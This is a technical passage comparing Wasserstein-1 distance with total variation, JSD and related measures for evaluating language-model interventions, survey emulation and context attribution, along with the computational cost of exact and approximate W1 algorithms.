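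The choice can decide whether a model looks useful at all. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had models play individual respondents to 59 poll questions about economics, each with four options. The models answered in free text, and another model sorted the answers into the options. These are the average errors of three base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text:

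| | TV | W1 (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.271 | 0.582 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.415 |

Olmo-3 32B does slightly worse by TV than assigning equal probabilities to all the answers, but its W1 error is 24% lower. It misplaces about as much probability as equal probabilities do, but by an average of 1.6 steps instead of 2.1. It also ranks below Qwen3-14B by TV and above it by W1. Across all groups of respondents, the base models do better than equal probabilities in 11 of 21 comparisons by TV and in 20 of 21 by W1. TV is more useful when the goal is to predict the percentage choosing each option, and W1 when the goal is to predict roughly where opinion lies on the scale.

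W1 alone doesn't show whether a model's answers are centred in the wrong place or too similar to each other. For this reason, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) also reports the mismatch in mean and spread when it compares models with people on business decisions such as prices and order quantities.

### Interventions on numbers and dates

Recent studies that intervene on a model's representation of numbers mostly use other measures. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for the direction in Llama-2-7B's activations that carries a person's birth year. They replaced one person's value along that direction with a second person's and checked whether the prediction changed to match. Their prompt ends with "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. They averaged the ten digits, weighted by probability, and took the squared gap between this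 "expected decade" and the second person's real decade. The mean squared gap was 13.7 for a direction from ordinary regression, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 for a direction from regularized regression, which penalizes large weights, and 6.4 for one trained on the outcome of the intervention.

Scoring by the expected decade can hide a failure. If the intervention leaves the model split evenly between the 1920s and the 1980s, the expected decade is the 1950s, which is a perfect score when the second person was born in the 1950s. W1 between this prediction and the right answer is three decades. Because the right answer is a single decade, W1 is the average absolute error, so it would have been easy to report.

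Other studies record only one answer per run. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), from which Emneby and colleagues took their setting, tracks the quantity the model expresses after each edit. *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) steers models that guess ages from photographs and records a single whole number. W1 between two single answers is the difference in years, so it would add information only if the researchers kept the full distribution.

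Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Moving the activations in a straight line made probability jump between days that are not adjacent, while moving them along a curve fitted through the activations for each day moved it through the days in between. They scored each path by its average Bhattacharyya distance from the model's natural outputs, which for weekdays was 0.93 for the straight line and 0.34 for the curve. This distance ignores the order of the days, but the comparison still reflects that order indirectly, because the model's natural outputs put most of the probability not given to the top answer on neighbouring days.

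W1 could express the jump in days. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the straight line might split the probability equally between Monday and Thursday, while the curve might split it equally between Tuesday and Wednesday. Both distributions have a TV of 0.5 from the nearest distribution with all its probability on one day, but the W1 distance is 1.5 days for the first and 0.5 for the second. Adding up W1 between successive steps of each path would not reveal the jump, because both paths move the probability three days in total.

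Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, also steered answers about months, days and clock times. They measured how much the new target's logit rose relative to the old one's. This doesn't show which answer the model gives when an intervention fails. A push from January towards July might leave the model on June or October, and W1 on a circle would give distances from July of 1 and 3 months respectively. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small model to output the largest number it had seen so far, from 1 to 1,000. Replacing one component of a number's representation changed which number the model reported at 92% of positions. A miss by 1 and a miss by 500 count equally towards this percentage.

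Even when the answers are numbers, the distance between them sometimes should not count. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to pick any whole number from 1 to 30 and measured how edits to single neurons changed its preference, using log-odds, KL divergence and TV. One edit lowered the probability of 17 from 0.596 to 0.492 and raised that of 15 from 0.404 to 0.507, which changed the model's choice. For this edit, TV is 0.10 and W1 is 0.21. Since every number is a valid answer, it is unclear why a switch to 15 should count as smaller than a switch to 28, so TV seems the better measure. In arithmetic, an answer that is off by one is still wrong. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) steers activations to repair wrong answers and scores the repair by accuracy, which suits that aim. W1 could still show whether the remaining errors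 had become smaller.

W1 is also little use when the input is a number but the output is not. For example, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) swaps the year in a model's activations and checks whether the verb changes tense.

### What the question leaves open

Many models write a number as several tokens, and W1 computed on each digit can badly misstate the error in the whole number. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the earth mover's distance to train models, gives the example of a correct answer of 0.98. A prediction of 1.01 is off by 0.03 and one of 1.98 is off by 1. But digit by digit, the first is off by 1 + 9 + 7 = 17 and the second by only 1. Weighting the digits by place value gives 1.97 and 1, which still ranks the second prediction as closer, because errors in different digits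 cannot cancel.

Fei and colleagues therefore added terms that compare each number as a whole. When they trained the model Yi-VL to read clocks, its average error was 56.6 minutes with the usual loss, 54.8 with the earth mover's distance on digits, and 26.6 with their full method.

To measure W1 properly, an experimenter needs the probability of each whole number. Huang and Liu multiplied the probability of each digit, given the digits before it, by the probability that no further digit follows. The last factor distinguishes the answer "1" from the start of "17". If they had used each digit's overall distribution instead, a model that splits its probability evenly between 19 and 20 would appear to give a quarter to each of 10, 19, 20 and 29.

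Finding each number's probability by multiplying its digit probabilities takes many model runs when there are many possible numbers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that probes can estimate the mean, median and quantiles of a model's numerical prediction from its hidden states, before it writes any digits. For distributions over numbers, W1 equals the average gap between matching quantiles, so a few quantiles from each distribution would approximate it.

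Models usually put some probability on tokens that are not answers. Most studies drop it and rescale the rest, which can hide a large effect. If an ablation leaves only 2% of the probability on years but keeps their relative proportions, W1 after rescaling is zero. The simplest remedy is to report the total probability on valid answers alongside W1, much as Santurkar and colleagues compared refusals separately. Wurgaft and colleagues kept an "other" class, which W1 could include at a fixed distance from every answer. That distance has to be at least half the range of the answers, as with a fixed distance to the attention sink.

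The experimenter must also choose between plain differences and ratios. If the true mass is 100 kg, a prediction of 10 kg is off by 90 and one of 300 kg is off by 200, so the first is better. In powers of ten, the first is off by 1 and the second by 0.48, so the second is better. Ratios suit quantities that span many sizes, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but they cannot handle zero. Some evidence suggests that models use ratios internally. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that interventions changed a model's comparison of two lengths most reliably when they targeted differences in logarithms. Plain differences suit dates, but weekdays and months usually need the circular version of W1. An exception is a question about deadlines within one calendar year, where January and December are 11 months apart.

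Rating scales have an order but no agreed distances between options. Santurkar and colleagues spaced the options evenly, except that they placed "Neither" or "About the same" in the middle when it was listed last. Even spacing can misjudge which of two wrong answers is closer to the right one. Suppose the options are "never", "rarely", "sometimes" and "always", and the right answer is "sometimes". Even spacing puts "always" closer, at one step away, than "never", at two. But if people use the four words for roughly 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% of occasions, "never" is closer, because it is off by 30 percentage points and "always" is off by 70.

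Comparing the predictions' cumulative distributions with the truth at each gap shows whether the choice of spacing could change the ranking. The spacing only sets how much each gap counts in the running-total formula, so a prediction whose cumulative distribution is closer to the truth at every gap has the lower W1 under any spacing. The ranking can depend on the spacing only if each prediction is closer at some gaps, as "never" and "always" are here.

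## Does it suit next-token predictions over a whole vocabulary?

The tokens in a vocabulary have no positions or numerical values from which to calculate distances. If an ablation moves 0.3 of the probability from "happy" to "glad", most readers would call that a smaller change than moving it to "galaxy", but the vocabulary doesn't include that information. To use W1, the experimenter has to supply a distance for every pair of tokens. Qwen2-7B has about 152,000 tokens and therefore about 11.5 billion pairs, too many to set by hand.

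### Distances from token embeddings

The usual solution is to compute the distances between tokens from a language model's embeddings, the vectors it stores for each token. Models use input embeddings to read text and output embeddings to compute logits, and some use the same vectors for both. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings.

Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, used output embeddings to train language models. Their cost for moving probability between two tokens is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$:

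$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}$$

The distance between two tokens is meant to be small if they can replace each other, such as "glad" and "happy", and large if they rarely fit the same context, such as "cat" and "galaxy". Suppose the next token in the training text is "glad" and two models both give it a probability of 0.5. The first model puts the remaining 0.5 on "happy", which is 0.3 away from "glad", and the second puts it on "galaxy", which is 0.95 away. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the same for both models, but the earth mover's distance is 0.15 for the first and about 0.48 for the second.

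To avoid searching for the best transport plan, Ren and colleagues used the plan that splits each token's predicted probability in the proportions of the target distribution, $\pi_{ij} = q_i p_j$. They describe the resulting value as an upper bound on the earth mover's distance. In ordinary training it equals the distance, because the target puts all its probability on one token and only one plan is possible.

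The shortcut fails when both distributions are spread out, as they are in an ablation experiment. If a prediction is split equally between "happy" and "glad", the shortcut gives a distance of 0.15 between that prediction and itself, instead of 0. Ren and colleagues proposed a different formula for that case. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality. If three embeddings point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from each to the next is 0.29, but the distance from the first to the last is 1.

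Adding their loss to the usual one made generated text more like human text, raising a standard score by an average of 6.2 points. Fine-tuning on 25,000 sentences raised results on eight language-understanding datasets by an average of 4 points. These results suggest that embedding distances are useful as a training signal, but they don't show that the distances measure the effect of an ablation well, since a training signal only has to be right on average.

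More recently, *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (Davoodi, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2026) used the earth mover's distance in Top-W, a method for choosing which tokens a model may sample from. Top-W scales each input embedding to length 1, subtracts the average over the vocabulary and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This last step, called whitening, stops a few highly variable coordinates from dominating. The ground metric is the straight-line distance between the resulting vectors, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

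Top-W keeps a set of tokens $S$ with total probability $\Gamma$, discards the others and rescales. Davoodi and colleagues prove that W1 between the original distribution $p$ and the cropped one $q_S$ is a product:

$$W_1(p,q_S) = (1-\Gamma)\; W_1\big(p(\cdot\mid \text{discarded}),\; p(\cdot\mid \text{kept})\big)$$

This W1 is again the product of TV and the average distance moved. Top-W balances it against the entropy of the kept tokens and a reward for keeping more probability.

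On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B answered 76.7% correctly with Top-W at a sampling temperature of 1, and 76.4% with Top-H, which uses probabilities and entropy but no distances. At a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more likely, it scored 73.1% with Top-W and 39.4% with Top-H.

The large gap is weak evidence for the ground metric, because it may come from Top-W keeping fewer tokens at high temperatures. Davoodi and colleagues do not report a run of Top-W with every distance set to 1, which would show how much the embeddings contribute. Top-W also scores the 1,200 most likely tokens by their probability and their distance from the set already kept, rather than computing W1, which would take too long at every step.

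### Which swaps become cheap

Embeddings are similar for tokens that fill the same place in a sentence, and this includes tokens that give different answers to a question. Numbers follow the same words and precede the same words, so "two" and "three" probably lie close together. The distances in this example are invented, but the pattern is plausible. In each row, an ablation moves 0.6 of the probability from one token to another:

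| Change | Distance | TV | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "happy" to "glad" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| "two" to "three" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| "two" to "galaxy" | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

The low W1 in the first row is what the experimenter wants. In the second row, it is misleading if the question is how many wings a mosquito has. The same problem affects the Mary-and-John task, where a circuit that answers "John" instead of "Mary" has failed completely, but two common first names are likely to have similar embeddings.

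Many tokens are also pieces of words. If a model splits "Amos" into "Am" and "os", its prediction at the start of the name assigns probabilities to fragments like "Am" rather than to whole names. The distance between "Am" and another fragment is a poor measure of how similar two names are, and an even poorer measure of whether the model has named the right person.

Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, used both kinds of measure in an interpretability experiment. They tried to push a model's predictions towards a chosen concept, such as places, by manipulating apparently unrelated ones. Their main score takes a set of target tokens $T$ that express the concept and weights each token's probability by its highest cosine similarity to any of them:

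$$c = \sum_{i} p_i \max_{j\in T} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Subtracting $c$ from 1 gives the smallest average cosine distance that probability must move to end up entirely on target tokens. The alternative score is the total probability on the target tokens. Subtracting that score from 1 gives the corresponding minimum when the distance between any two different tokens is 1, which is a total variation distance.

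When Gong and colleagues added text to the prompt, the cosine score changed by about 10%, and the relative change in the total-probability score was 10 to 100 times larger in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that the effect was concentrated on a few target tokens. Some of the gap may come from dividing by different starting values. Suppose the target tokens' total probability rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and every other token has a cosine of 0.3 with its nearest target. The total probability is then 11 times as high, but the cosine score $c$ rises by only 2.3%, because it was already 0.30.

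The choice of score also changed how the models compared. On the cosine score, interventions along feature directions had the largest effect in Pythia-70M, followed by Gemma-2-2B and then GPT-2 Small. On total probability, the effects in Gemma were comparable to those in the two smaller models. Each model has its own embeddings, so a distance of 0.3 in one model may not mean the same as 0.3 in another.

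### A comparison of five measures

*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares W1 with four other measures on whole-vocabulary predictions. The paper studies models that answer questions from supplied documents, and tries to find the sentence each answer depended on.

Their method, ARC-JSD, works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer using all the sentences in the documents.
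2. The method deletes one sentence and runs the model again on the same answer, to get a new next-token distribution at each of its tokens.
3. It computes the JSD between the old and new distributions at each token and adds up the results.
4. It repeats this for every sentence, and picks the one with the highest total.

The tests of ARC-JSD used up to 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. MuSiQue was the hardest to search. The documents for each of its questions contain 94 sentences on average, and answering takes several steps of reasoning. The models were Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. An attribution counted as correct if the top-ranked sentence matched the one marked in the dataset. On average, ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier methods that need no extra training, and it was up to three times faster.

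To compare measures, Li, Chen and colleagues replaced JSD with KL divergence, W1, TV or maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares distributions through a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,q) = \sum_{i,j}(p_i-q_i)\,k(i,j)\,(p_j-q_j)$$

Like W1, MMD requires the experimenter to decide which tokens are alike. If the kernel $k$ is 1 for identical tokens and 0 otherwise, MMD is a rescaled RMSD.

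JSD had the best trade-off between accuracy and computation on MuSiQue with all four models, and the paper reports the same result on the other two datasets. TV and KL take about as much computation as JSD, so their worse trade-off must come mainly from lower accuracy. W1 and MMD take much more, so their trade-off could be worse even if they found the right sentence as often as JSD.

The result for W1 is also hard to interpret because Li, Chen and colleagues do not specify its ground metric. They mention three possibilities: a distance of 1 between any two different tokens, the number of character edits between them, and the cosine distance between their embeddings. With the first, W1 equals TV, so the comparison would not test whether nearness between tokens matters.

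Other checks support using JSD to locate important components, but do not compare it with the alternatives. Li, Chen and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and MLP into a next-token distribution and ranked them by JSD. They then weakened each of the top five wherever it seemed to push the model away from the answer. On questions from another dataset, the share of answers that contradicted the truth fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with a fall to 12.7% when they weakened five random components.

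Their scores must be on a different scale from the one the definition implies. A single token can add at most $\ln 2$, or 1 bit, to the total, but one published example gives a score of 41.86 for the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre", which cannot contain the 42 tokens this would require. If the scales differ only by a constant factor, the ranking of sentences would not change.

### Does JSD detect a change of answer?

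Li, Chen and colleagues object to TV because it depends on how much probability moves and not on where it moves. They give an example with three tokens, in which two different changes both move 0.05. One takes it from the least likely token, and the other takes it from the top token and makes the second token the likeliest. They conclude that TV is too coarse, but they do not give the JSD for either change. It can be calculated from their numbers:

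| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Top token | TV | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 1 | – | – |
| Shift from the tail | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0180 |
| Shift from the top | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0013 |

JSD is almost 14 times higher for the shift that leaves the answer unchanged than for the other shift. On this example it is worse than TV, which gives both shifts the same value. KL divergence from the full distribution to the changed one has the same fault as JSD, since it is infinite for the first shift and 0.005 for the second.

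The reason becomes clear from an approximation for small changes. If $m_i$ is the average of $p_i$ and $q_i$, expanding the logarithms in the definition of JSD gives

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \frac{(p_i-q_i)^2}{m_i}$$

Dividing by $m_i$ makes the same absolute change count more for an unlikely token. A change of 0.05 contributes 0.0025/0.025 = 0.1 to the sum for token 3 in the first shift, but only 0.0025/0.495 = 0.005 for token 1 in the second. The approximation gives 0.0132 for the first shift and 0.0013 for the second. The first value is too low because token 3 loses all its probability, which isn't a small change relative to its average.

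Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, the model probably did not use the documents. For a one-token answer, the shift from the top scores 0.002 bits, so it would fall below this threshold even though it changed the answer. The shift from the tail would exceed the threshold, at 0.026 bits, without changing the answer.

They also argue that moving probability between the top two tokens has a large effect on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, and that a shift in the tail does not. But by their own formula, the log-odds between tokens 3 and 2 become infinitely negative in the first shift. The log-odds between the top two tokens do change more in the second shift, but only about twice as much (0.21 compared with 0.11).

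If the model always picks the most likely token, the change of top token matters, because the second shift changes the output and the first does not. If the model samples, the second shift lowers the chance of token 1 from 52% to 47%, and the first lowers the chance of token 3 from 5% to zero. Neither shift then changes the chance of any outcome by more than 5 percentage points, so TV correctly gives them the same value.

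If the example doesn't favour JSD, JSD's accuracy may instead come from how the scores add up over an answer. Suppose deleting one sentence completely changes the prediction at a single token. Deleting another shifts the prediction at each of 20 tokens from an even split between two words to 45% and 55%. The total TV is 1 for both, but the total JSD is 0.69 for the first and 0.025 for the second, because JSD grows roughly with the square of a small change. A sentence that supplies a fact should mostly affect the few tokens that state it. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", for example, "two" contributed the most to the JSD.

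W1 doesn't reliably detect a change of answer either. In the three-token example, it is 0.05 times the distance between the two tokens involved. If tokens 1 and 2 are 0.3 apart and tokens 2 and 3 are 0.95 apart, W1 is 0.048 for the shift from the tail and 0.015 for the shift from the top. Swapping the two distances swaps the two W1 values. MMD behaves the same way, with a distance derived from the kernel. The simplest way to find out whether the top token has changed is to compare the top tokens directly.

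### The objections to W1

Li, Chen and colleagues make four objections to using W1 over a vocabulary: there is no standard ground metric, a fixed metric ignores context, the experimenter must make arbitrary choices, and the time to compute W1 exactly grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Computation time is a practical obstacle that doesn't affect whether W1 would measure the right thing.

There is no standard ground metric for tokens. Ren and colleagues used cosine distance between output embeddings, while Davoodi and colleagues used straight-line distance between whitened input embeddings. Counting character edits is worse than either, because it puts "Paris" closer to "Party" (two edits) than to "Lyon" (five), even though Paris and Lyon are both cities. Using TV or JSD instead of W1 is also a decision about token similarity, since neither treats moving probability to a synonym as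 a smaller change than moving it to an unrelated token. Their advantage is that everyone who uses them makes the same assumption.

Sometimes the arbitrary choices cannot change the conclusion. If the distances between different tokens all lie between 0.3 and 1, W1 is between 0.3 and 1 times TV, so an ablation with more than 3.3 times the TV of another has the higher W1 under any such ground metric. When the TVs are closer than that, an experimenter can compute W1 with several embeddings and check whether the ranking changes. Li, Chen and colleagues predict that it often would, but they do not measure this.

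The study does rely on embedding similarities elsewhere. To confirm that JSD had found the right components, it used the cosine similarity of output embeddings to measure whether each layer moved the model's most likely token closer to the answer token. If such similarities are too unreliable for W1, they are also a doubtful check on JSD.

The most serious objection is that how close two tokens are in meaning depends on context. After "We'll be back in", the difference between "two" and "three" may not matter, but after "A mosquito has" it determines whether the answer is true. One table of distances cannot be right for both. Distances computed separately for each layer and position would take context into account, but Li, Chen and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of computation and makes the reasoning circular, because the model's own internal state would then determine how large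 a change in its output appears.

### When embeddings help, and a simpler alternative

An embedding-based W1 is most informative for open-ended text, where many continuations are acceptable. Two ablations may each misplace 0.3 of the probability, but one may swap near-synonyms while the other makes the text incoherent. Dividing W1 by TV gives the average distance the misplaced probability moves, which might be 0.3 for the first ablation and 0.95 for the second. W1 adds little to TV if most of the misplaced probability moves between unrelated tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues note that cosine distances in language embeddings tend to concentrate around similar values. When they do, W1 is little more than a rescaled TV, as it can be with value vectors.

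W1 over embeddings can be small despite an important change in the output when the answer is a name, a number, a date, or a choice such as "yes" or "no". The wrong answers are the same kind of word as the right one, so they are likely to be among its nearest neighbours. For numbers, the experimenter can use the numerical distance between the answers instead, if a near miss should count as partly right.

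For other short answers, the experimenter can group the tokens by hand. Tokens that express the same answer to the prompt, such as "two", "Two" and "2", get a distance of 0, and tokens in different groups get a distance of 1. W1 then equals the TV between the groups' total probabilities, so the experimenter needs neither embeddings nor a search for a transport plan. If an ablation moves a probability of 0.6 from "two" to "2", the ordinary TV is 0.6 and the grouped TV is 0. If the 0.6 moves to "three" instead, both are 0.6. The experimenter has to choose the groups for each prompt, but usually only a few tokens have enough probability to matter.

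## What does it cost in computation and in samples?

Total variation and RMSD take one pass over the two distributions, whatever the outcomes are. The amount of computation W1 needs depends on the ground metric. When the outcomes lie on a line, W1 is about as fast to compute as total variation, but an exact calculation over a whole vocabulary can take weeks for a single pair of predictions.

### Exact calculation

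For two full distributions on a line, the running-total formula needs one pass. If the experimenter has samples instead of probabilities, the quickest method is to sort both samples and pair their values in order. For example, the samples 3, 9, 4 and 5, 2, 8 become 3, 4, 9 and 2, 5, 8. Each pair differs by 1, so W1 is 1. Sorting a million numbers takes about 20 million comparisons, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

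W1 is also quick to compute under any ground metric if one distribution puts all its probability on a single outcome $j$. Only one transport plan exists, so W1 is the weighted sum $\sum_i p_i\,d(i,j)$. Comparing a next-token distribution with a known correct token therefore needs only the distance from each token to the correct one, not a table of all pairwise distances.

In general, computing W1 between two distributions over $n$ outcomes means solving a linear programme, which minimizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the $n^2$ entries of the transport plan, and standard exact solvers take time roughly proportional to $n^3$. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, the distance table alone has 23 billion entries, or about 92 GB at four bytes each. At a billion steps per second, $n^3$ steps would take 40 days, which is why Li, Chen and colleagues objected to the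 amount of computation.

| Case | Time for W1 | Steps for $n$ = 152,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full distributions on a line | $n$ | 152,000 |
| Samples on a line | $n \log n$ | 2.6 million |
| One distribution is a single outcome | $n$ | 152,000 |
| Any distances, exact | about $n^3$ | 3.5 million billion |
| Any distances, Sinkhorn (below) | $n^2$ per pass | 23 billion per pass |

Theorists have much faster algorithms. Computing W1 means finding the flow that moves probability the least total distance through a network linking every starting outcome to every destination. The best flow algorithms take time almost proportional to the number of links, which is $n^2$. *Approximating High-Dimensional Earth Mover's Distance as Fast as Closest Pair* (Beretta, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $n^2$ when the outcomes are points in space, such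 as embeddings, and a small relative error $\delta$ is acceptable.

The algorithm works with the dual form of W1, which has $2n$ unknowns but $n^2$ constraints. It repeatedly proposes a solution and gives more weight to the constraints that solution violates. Listing every constraint would already take $n^2$ steps, so the algorithm samples them, using a fast method for finding the closest pair of points. The running time is $n^{2-c}$, where $c$ is proportional to $\delta^{1/3}/\log(1/\delta)$, compared with $\delta^2$ in the previous best algorithm.

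If the constants of proportionality were 1, allowing a 10% error on 152,000 points would reduce the computation by a factor of about 11 relative to $n^2$, compared with 1.1 before. The real constants may be much less favourable, so the result doesn't yet give experimenters a practical tool.

### Limits on faster algorithms

*Tight Pair Query Lower Bounds for Matching and Earth Mover's Distance* (2025) proves that if the distances come from an arbitrary table, any algorithm must look up nearly $n^2$ of them even to estimate W1 to within a small fixed error. The bound is on the number of look-ups, so it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

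The proof turns a matching problem into a W1 problem. Suppose there are $n$ workers and $n$ jobs, and at most $\mu$ workers can have suitable jobs at the same time. Let the distance between a worker and a job be 1/2 if they suit each other and 1 if they don't. W1 between the workers and the jobs is then $1 - \mu/2n$, so an estimate of W1 from few look-ups would also give an estimate of $\mu$. The paper shows that $\mu$ can't be estimated with few look-ups, so W1 can't be either.

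This bound doesn't apply to embeddings, because an algorithm can use their coordinates instead of looking up distances. The lower bounds for embeddings are conditional. Dhruv Rohatgi showed in 2019 that, if the orthogonal-vectors conjecture is true, computing W1 exactly takes about $n^2$ time even when the number of dimensions grows extremely slowly with $n$. Under this conjecture, no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection of vectors of zeros and ones substantially faster than by checking every pair.

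The conjecture lost much of its support in October 2026 because the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which implies it, was refuted. SETH is the claim that as $k$ grows, no algorithm for the logic problem $k$-SAT does substantially better than trying all $2^n$ combinations. In $k$-SAT, the task is to set $n$ true-or-false variables so that a set of conditions all hold, with at most $k$ variables in each condition. OpenAI refuted both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation.

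The conjecture may still be true. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) points out that the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. The argument from SETH shows that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast one for $k$-SAT. It doesn't show the converse, so the new $k$-SAT algorithm does not refute the conjecture.

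In the same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted two more assumptions that researchers had used to prove conditional lower bounds, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about finding shortest paths in a network. Rohatgi's bound is therefore now weaker evidence that fast exact algorithms for W1 are impossible.

None of this makes W1 faster to compute today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Williams's algorithm for the three-number problem takes time proportional to $n^{1.9992}$ instead of $n^2$. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% before overheads.

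### The Sinkhorn algorithm

In practice, researchers usually approximate W1 with the Sinkhorn algorithm. It adds a penalty that favours spread-out transport plans, which makes the best plan much easier to find:

$$W_\varepsilon(p,q) = \min_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{i,j} d(i,j)\,\pi_{ij} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p\otimes q)\Big)$$

Here $p\otimes q$ is the plan with entries $p_i q_j$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the smoothing. The algorithm works as follows:

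1. Fill a table with the values $p_i\,q_j\,e^{-d(i,j)/\varepsilon}$, so that long moves get small entries.
2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it sum to $p_i$.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it sum to $q_j$. This slightly upsets the row sums.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns both have the right sums, to within a chosen tolerance.
5. Use the finished table as the transport plan.

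Each pass takes about $n^2$ multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ need more passes. They also produce entries too small for the computer to represent, so careful implementations store their logarithms instead.

The smoothing biases the result upwards. Suppose $p$ and $q$ both put 0.5 on each of two outcomes that are 1 apart, so W1 is 0. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the Sinkhorn plan needlessly swaps 27% of the probability between them, and $W_\varepsilon$ is 0.38. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the plan swaps almost nothing, but $W_\varepsilon$ is still 0.07 because it includes the penalty. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound that $W_\varepsilon$ exceeds W1 by at most $\varepsilon\ln n$ for $n$ outcomes.

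The usual correction subtracts the score that each distribution gets when compared with itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(p,q) = W_\varepsilon(p,q) - \tfrac{1}{2}W_\varepsilon(p,p) - \tfrac{1}{2}W_\varepsilon(q,q)$$

This makes the score zero for identical distributions, but it can be too low for others. If $q$ puts everything on the first outcome instead, W1 is 0.5. The corrected score is 0.47 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.31 with $\varepsilon = 1$. As $\varepsilon$ increases further, the score approaches 0.25, which is half the energy distance. On a line, this limit equals the Cramér distance, so with heavy smoothing the corrected score also gives little weight to small but distant errors. Repeating the calculation with a smaller $\varepsilon$ shows whether the smoothing affects the conclusion.

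### Slicing and dropping outcomes

The sliced distance avoids the search for a transport plan. It projects all the points onto many random lines, computes W1 on each line, and averages the results. A vocabulary's embeddings stay the same across comparisons, so an experimenter can project and sort them once. Each comparison over 100 lines then takes about 15 million steps.

Slicing requires coordinates, so it can't use distances such as the number of character edits. It also shrinks distances, because most lines in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given move. In 4,000 dimensions, a move of length 1 has an average length of 0.013 after projection onto a random line.

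Multiplying by a constant corrects this shrinkage when a whole distribution shifts, but not for every change. Suppose $p$ is split equally between two opposite corners of a square with sides of length 2, and $q$ between the other two corners. W1 is 2. On a line parallel to any side, $p$ and $q$ have identical projections, and the sliced distance, which averages over all directions, is 0.75. Shifting a whole distribution by 2 also gives a W1 of 2, but its sliced distance is 1.27. Slicing can therefore rank two ablations differently from W1.

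Another option is to keep only the most likely tokens, such as the top 1,000 under each of two models. That leaves at most 2,000 tokens, and a table of their pairwise distances takes 16 MB. An exact solver can handle a problem of that size in seconds or minutes.

By the triangle inequality, dropping tokens and rescaling the rest changes W1 by at most $(r_p + r_q)\,d_{\max}$, where $r_p$ and $r_q$ are the shares of probability dropped from the two distributions and $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between tokens. If the largest distance is 2, dropping 2% from each distribution could change W1 by as much as 0.08. That error could be larger than the effect being measured, since an ablation that moves 5% of the probability by a distance of 1 has a W1 of 0.05. Keeping enough tokens to cover a fixed share of both distributions, such as 99.9%, is safer than keeping a fixed number of tokens, because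 a damaged model may spread its probability over many more of them.

Cao, Do and Thai (2026) use the same kind of restriction in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's hidden states (its internal vectors for each token) into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper represents each feature by the $K$ contexts that activate it most, weighted by activation strength, and uses a Wasserstein distance to find features with similar meanings in different layers. With $K = 100$, each comparison would need only 10,000 distances. The drawback is that contexts where a feature is weakly active don't affect the result.

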